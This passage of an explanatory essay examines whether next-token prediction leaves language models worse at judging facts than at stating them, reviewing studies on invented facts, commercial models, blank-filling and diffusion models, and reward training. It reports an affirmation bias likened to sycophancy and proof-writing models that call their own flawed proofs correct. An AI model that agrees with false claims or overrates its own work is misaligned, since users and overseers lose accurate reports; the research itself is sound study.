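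In the third experiment, the researchers replaced the answer in every sentence and continued training. The models then generated the new answer and almost never gave the old one, but when asked to verify the answers, they accepted both.

These models learned to give usable verdicts on facts before they could state those facts, which is the opposite of what the strong conclusion predicts. They were trained only on correct statements, so what a network learns by predicting a sentence can evidently carry over to when someone asks it for a judgment.

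Affirming both cures, however, is what one would expect from training without labelled errors. As the model becomes more likely to name the new cure, it becomes less likely to name the old one, but it judges whether each is true in a separate prediction. The training text contains no statement that Hoibalbali is no longer the cure, so nothing directly lowers the probability of "true" when someone asks about it.

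Some of those verdicts may not be mistakes. A disease can have two cures, so text about a second cure is no reason for a model to reject the first. The behaviour is clearly wrong only for facts that allow one answer at a time, such as who holds an office.

All eight models in the study were instruction-tuned, so they could already give verdicts before they read about Hoibalbali. The researchers chose these models so that poor question-answering wouldn't confuse the results. They tried training on the bare sentences, but this badly damaged the models' ability to follow instructions, so they presented each sentence in the format of a user's message. The study shows that the models' ability to give verdicts extends to new facts learned by prediction alone, but it doesn't show that prediction created this ability.

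This may also explain why the order differs from that in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy network, which memorised facts first and separated true from false later. The models in *The Future of Facts* only had to apply a distinction they already had, while the toy network had to develop it from scratch.

The wrong answers in the verification test may also have been too easy. According to the appendix, they pair an invented name with a real one, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A model could reject these because it already knows about malaria, and accept the right pairing because it recognises the invented names. The researchers avoided pairing an invented disease with the wrong invented drug because, they argue, such a question has no well-defined answer. But the training sentences give each disease a cure, so offering the cure for a different invented disease would test whether a model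 had learned which drug treats which disease.

Simple recognition could explain all three results. A model that approves any pairing it has read before would need little training, might still recognise the pairing after it could no longer recall the answer, and would approve both the old cure and the new one. It would judge familiar facts correctly but would also approve errors it had read before.

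### Biases in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3

The table shows averages of the same researchers' results for commercial models at low reasoning effort on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The last column shows the verdicts after the earlier correction for guessing.

| Model | Answers right when asked | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Verdicts, corrected for guessing |
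|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | −22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 34% |

Every model appears much better at judging than at answering before the correction, but most are about equally good at both after it. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, did worse than guessing. GPT-5.4 has an advantage at judging basketball scores from around 2013, but it disappears in an average that also includes easy stock prices and nearly impossible lottery numbers.

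All the models except Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted true statements more reliably than they rejected false ones. Asking GPT-5.4 Mini to reason for longer widened this gap, raising the share of true statements it accepted from 71 to 91 per cent but lowering the share of false ones it rejected from 54 to 43 per cent. The researchers call this an affirmation bias and compare it to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. All of these models had extensive post-training, so the results don't show whether the bias began in pretraining.

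Models still make some errors on subjects with plenty of coverage. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were both usually right about stock prices, but they accepted the same false price 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. This is presumably partly because the researchers changed each price by no more than 2 per cent, so some false prices were very close to the true ones. Because the models' errors overlap, a second opinion from another company's model is less useful than the two models' separate error rates suggest.

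The Billboard chart is a natural version of the experiment with changed facts, because only one song can hold a given place in a given week. The models were most likely to accept a song from the wrong week if it held the place one week earlier or later, and this tendency faded by five weeks away. Gemini 3 Flash made about as many errors with songs from later weeks as with songs from earlier ones. A song from a later week can't be an outdated answer, so Gemini's errors look more like confusion about dates. GPT-5.4 made more of its errors with songs from earlier weeks, which is closer to what happened with the invented facts.

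## Is the training objective the cause of the gaps that are found?

Nobody has shown that next-token prediction causes language models to judge worse than they produce. A few experiments compare models with different training objectives, but most also change the data, the network or the later training. Their results suggest that the objective can affect how well a model judges relative to how well it produces. When a model does judge worse, other plausible causes include a shortage of judgments in the training text and overconfidence acquired in post-training.

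### Models that learned by filling in blanks

Jiang and colleagues tested whether next-token pretraining was part of the reason models gained so little from choosing among their own answers. They repeated the experiment with Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) and Flan-UL2 (20 billion), which were pretrained to fill in short runs of words removed from a text. For example, the model might receive "The capital of Australia is ___ of about half a million people" and have to write "Canberra, a city". The loss covers only the missing words.

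The table gives DG-DIFF, the change in score when a model picks one of its own answers instead of taking one at random. MT-Bench is scored out of 10 and the other tests out of 100.

| Test | Two Flan models, average | 14 next-token models, average | Best next-token model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 5.0 | −0.99 | 3.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 5.4 | 0.06 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | 0.9 | −0.76 | 2.2 |
| MT-Bench | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.19 |

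The averages exaggerate the difference on trivia, because LLaMA-2 7B's very poor result pulls the next-token average down. Choosing raised Flan-UL2's score from 52.7 to 56.9, and it raised the score of LLaMA-2 70B, which answered about equally well, from 53.2 to 56.4. The difference is clearer on TruthfulQA, but answers there get credit only if they are both true and informative, so a model can gain by preferring a fuller answer to an evasive one, without detecting any falsehood.

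The result also doesn't fit the argument about next-token prediction cleanly, because filling in blanks doesn't reward verdicts either. If the lack of a reward for verdicts made models bad judges, the Flan models should have been bad judges too. They also write the missing words from left to right, one token at a time. Perhaps filling a gap gives a model practice at checking whether words agree with the text on both sides, but that would be a different explanation.

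Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from this comparison because the Flan models differ from the others in more than their objective. They learned from different text, and unlike the others, their networks have one part that processes the prompt and another that generates the reply. Their developers then trained them on the Flan collection of more than 1,800 tasks, many of which involve making a choice or assigning a label.

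### Separating the objective from everything else

Two of these differences matter even when the pretraining text is the same. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the network processes the first answer in a list without any information about the second. In the part of a Flan model that processes the prompt, each token can draw on the whole prompt. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, made the same change to an ordinary next-token model during instruction tuning, and its results improved significantly. So a change to the network can help a model whose pretraining objective was next-token prediction.

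Instruction tuning can also reverse the ranking of objectives. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022), Wang, Roberts and colleagues trained six combinations of network and objective on 168 billion tokens each and tested them on 30 datasets. The next-token models did best straight after pretraining, but the models that had learned by filling in blanks did best after further training on a mixture of tasks with instructions. The Flan models were trained both to fill in blanks and to follow instructions, so their advantage may come from the combination. It may also have little to do with judging, because these 30 datasets didn't test whether models could judge their own answers.

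Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) compared the most closely matched models in *Seq vs Seq*. They trained pairs of models, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with nearly the same recipe. One model in each pair learned to predict the next token, while the other learned to fill in blanks using the text on both sides.

The models trained to fill in blanks were better at classification, and the next-token models were better at generating text. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a blank-filling model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 per cent and a next-token model with 400 million scored 88.2. Weller and colleagues also took a billion-parameter blank-filling model and trained it further on next-token prediction. On a multiple-choice exam, this model scored 37.0 per cent and the model trained only on next-token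 prediction scored 27.0. On GSM8K, where a model has to write out solutions to maths problems, the further-trained model scored 18.9 and the next-token model scored 32.0.

This is good evidence that the training objective, together with the direction in which a network can attend, affects which tasks a model is better at. It's weaker evidence about judging, because the models learned MNLI from labelled examples after pretraining and weren't tested on judging their own answers. Neither objective rewards verdicts, so the lack of such a reward can't explain why their results differ.

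### Training on text with wrong words in it

Diffusion language models make it possible to reward error detection without adding any verdicts. The most common kind starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in no fixed order. It trains on texts with some of the words hidden. Every word it can see in training is correct, so it gets no practice at finding mistakes. Once it has filled in a blank, it can't change the word.

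von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion*, changed this by replacing some words with random ones during training. The model then has to work out which of the visible words are wrong as well as what belongs in the blanks. They trained models of the same size on the same web text, with and without random words, and had each model revise its finished text by replacing words it considered unlikely.

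All the models with 320 million parameters replaced up to 10 per cent of the tokens in their text, but only those trained on random words clearly improved it. One model changed "France" to "Mexico" in "Mexico City is the largest city in France". The best revisions lowered perplexity by 55 per cent, as measured with a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. (Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.) The models trained on random words also judged the overall quality of their own texts better.

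Among models with 110 million parameters, training with random words worsened perplexity on real text from 23.05 to 24.38 when the share of random words peaked at 20 per cent, an increase of about 0.06 nats per token. Von Rütte and colleagues attribute the increase to the harder task, which takes up more of the network's capacity.

This experiment comes closest of these to testing the objective itself. It supports the idea that a model learns to find errors when the loss rewards it for finding them. But the models are tiny, and the experiment measures only a likelihood score for each word, so it doesn't test verdicts. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) also points out that random words aren't the mistakes a model tends to make. An error like "the largest city in teaspoon" is easier to catch than one like "the largest city in France". *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026)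 describes a way to train on more realistic errors by having the model fill in blanks and then correct its own wrong words.

Models can also gain some ability to detect errors without being trained to detect them. In *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), researchers altered tokens in 2,000 samples and tested an image-and-text model that had been trained only to fill in blanks. The model gave the altered tokens much lower probabilities than the correct ones. *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) says that the ability of masked diffusion models to correct themselves is still poorly understood.

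Diffusion models aren't better judges in general, either. In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) asked base models about things that don't exist. The diffusion model LLaDA-8B failed to notice that they didn't exist 87 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the next-token model LLaMA-3-8B. A better-controlled comparison is between the diffusion model Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, because Dream's training started from Qwen's weights. Dream failed 98.5 per cent of the time and Qwen 94 per cent. Next-token prediction even has an advantage in judging text, according to *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration* (2026), because it gives a model a likelihood for each token it writes, which diffusion models can't easily compute.

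None of these studies asks a diffusion model to choose among its own answers, so Jiang and colleagues' experiment still lacks a direct counterpart.

### Rewarding only correct answers

Researchers can also strengthen the reward for producing answers and see whether judging also improves. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* describes such an experiment with three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. One version of each model received a reward for solving maths problems correctly, and another only for judging its own solutions correctly. All of them then judged solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

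| Model size | Verdicts right before training | After rewards for answers | After rewards for verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.58% | 45.95% | 62.31% |
| 3B | 59.82% | 55.19% | 65.69% |
| 7B | 64.46% | 68.84% | 69.50% |

The researchers conclude that learning to produce better answers doesn't bring a matching improvement in judging. This describes the two smaller models well, but the 7B model gained 4.4 points in judging from rewards for answers, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from rewards for verdicts. Three models are too few to tell whether larger models learn to judge by learning to solve or whether the 7B result is an exception.

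The evidence about models' judgments of their own answers is more consistent, but it comes mainly from the 1.5B model. In one test, the researchers combined the model's verdicts with a majority vote among its answers. When the model had been trained on answers, its verdicts lowered the score on two of four problem sets, by 1.2 and 2.2 points, and hardly changed it on the others. When it had been trained on verdicts, they raised the score on three sets. The largest gain, 3.4 points, came from a competition with only 30 problems, so it amounts to one more correct answer.

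Training on verdicts alone also made the models about as good at solving problems as training on answers did.

These results come from post-training with a reward that depended only on the final answer, not from next-token prediction. They show that a model can get better at producing answers without getting better at judging them, which makes the same outcome more plausible for pretraining. However, pretraining text contains corrections and grades, so pretraining may teach judging better than this reward did.

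### Models that approve their own flawed proofs

The AI company DeepSeek met a similar problem when it trained a model to write mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with rewards for correct final answers often accept invalid proofs, even when the flaws are obvious. A model can reach the right answer by luck or despite bad reasoning, so it can earn the reward without noticing a faulty step.

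Shao and colleagues therefore trained a separate judge, or verifier, on proofs that experts had marked 0, 0.5 or 1. Rewarding it for the right mark wasn't enough, because it could give a flawed proof the right mark while reporting flaws that weren't there. They added a second judge to check whether the reported flaws were real.

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier's marks as rewards to train a model that wrote proofs. When they asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Pretraining is unlikely to be the main cause, because the proof writer started as a copy of the verifier, with the same ability to find flaws. Its further training rewarded only the quality of its proofs, which may have weakened that ability. Alternatively, the model may have tended to rate a proof too favorably when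 it had just written it.

The remedy was to reward honest assessment as well:

reward = 0.76 × mark for the proof + 0.24 × mark for the self-assessment

In training, the model gets a reward of 0 for writing a worthless proof and calling it perfect, 0.24 for writing a worthless proof and accurately describing its flaws, and 1 for writing a perfect proof and recognising it as such. After this training, the model usually found the real problems in proofs it couldn't complete. Of its 32 attempts at each problem, the one it rated highest also got a much better score than average from the verifier. A modest reward for judging therefore made a large difference, whatever gaps pretraining had left.

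### Other possible causes

One rival explanation is that the training text contains too few judgments. If so, the loss formula would not be at fault, and the remedy would be to change the text. The verdict training above fits this explanation, since 1,000 steps of it raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by almost 17 points, and so do Song and colleagues' results on Sudoku. This explanation is close to the weaker version of the original argument, in which pretraining rewards judging too rarely.

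Models may also struggle with the way researchers ask for a judgment. A judging prompt contains the question and all the candidate answers, so it's longer than the original question and less like ordinary text. Jiang and colleagues list this as a limitation they couldn't test properly, because padding the shorter prompt might have had its own effects. But some of their other results suggest that length isn't the main cause. When they made the wrong answers easier to spot, models chose much better from the same kind of list. And when they tripled the number of worked examples in the judging prompt, which made it even longer, DG-DIFF on GSM8K rose from −2.8 to 0.1 for LLaMA-2 7B Chat and from −5.9 to −3.9 for the 70B version, though it fell from −5.5 to −6.8 for the 13B.

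The unfamiliar form of the question is more likely to be the problem than its length. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the scores models give to candidate answers when generating with the scores they give when judging. The two disagreed substantially even when the task was to predict the next word. On that task, the model's own probabilities contain the relevant information, but it seems to lack a reliable way to turn them into a verdict. Training the models to rank candidates the same way in both cases narrowed the gap by an average of 31.8 per cent.

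Post-training may also contribute to the gaps, since people and reward systems may favour answers that sound confident. In Jiang and colleagues' results for GSM8K, the chat version of every LLaMA-2 model had a lower DG-DIFF than the base version, with the 70B model's score falling from 2.2 to −5.9. With LLaMA-3, however, the 8B model's score rose from −3.6 to 1.0 after post-training, and the 70B model's hardly changed. The effect seems to depend on how developers post-train the model. Post-training also can't explain the poor results of some base models, such as LLaMA-2 7B on trivia.

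Finally, some answers, such as an obscure person's birthday, are hard to check no matter how a model is trained. This explains much of the variation between tasks, but not the differences between models on the same task, such as the Flan models' larger gains on trivia.

These causes can act together. For example, a base model might have seen few judgments of proofs and then learned in post-training to present every proof with confidence.

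### An experiment that could decide

To measure how much each cause contributes, researchers would have to train models from scratch, changing one thing at a time and keeping the architecture, number of parameters and amount of computation the same.

The first set of models would differ only in their training text. Researchers could start with a corpus of 100 billion tokens and remove as many marks, corrections and reviews as possible. They would then replace a small share of the remaining text, perhaps 0.1 per cent for one model and 1 per cent for another, with answers followed by accurate verdicts. Other models would get the same answers with the verdicts shuffled, so that "correct" and "incorrect" appeared as often as before but carried no information. A model trained without verdicts should see the same questions and correct answers, so that it could learn the same facts.

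If accurate verdicts improved judging but shuffled ones didn't, the models had lacked informative judgments. If both kinds helped about equally, the models had mainly lacked practice with the question format.

The second set would use the same text but different objectives: next-token prediction, filling in blanks, and filling in blanks while also correcting wrong words. Wang and colleagues trained one type of network, with a two-way view of its prompt, both to continue texts and to fill in blanks, so researchers could keep the network the same. Models learn to produce text faster under some objectives than others, and a model that answers badly can improve more by choosing among its answers. The fairest comparison would therefore be between models that answer equally well, even if they reached that level at different points in training.

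All the models should judge their own answers and a shared set of right and wrong answers. Researchers should test them before any post-training, with a few examples in the prompt to show how to reply, then give every model the same post-training and test them again. A gap that appeared only in the second test would come from post-training. A gap that stayed the same regardless of the training text and objective would suggest that the answers were simply hard to check.

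Parts of this comparison are already practical. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared a next-token model and a diffusion model trained on identical data with the same amount of compute, but the models had at most 163 million parameters and were trained on only 50 million tokens. Models that small can hardly answer trivia questions, let alone judge the answers. Wang and colleagues' models, which anyone can download, have about 5 billion parameters or more. Running Jiang and colleagues' test on them would take little compute and would show whether the Flan models' advantage remains when the pretraining text is the same.
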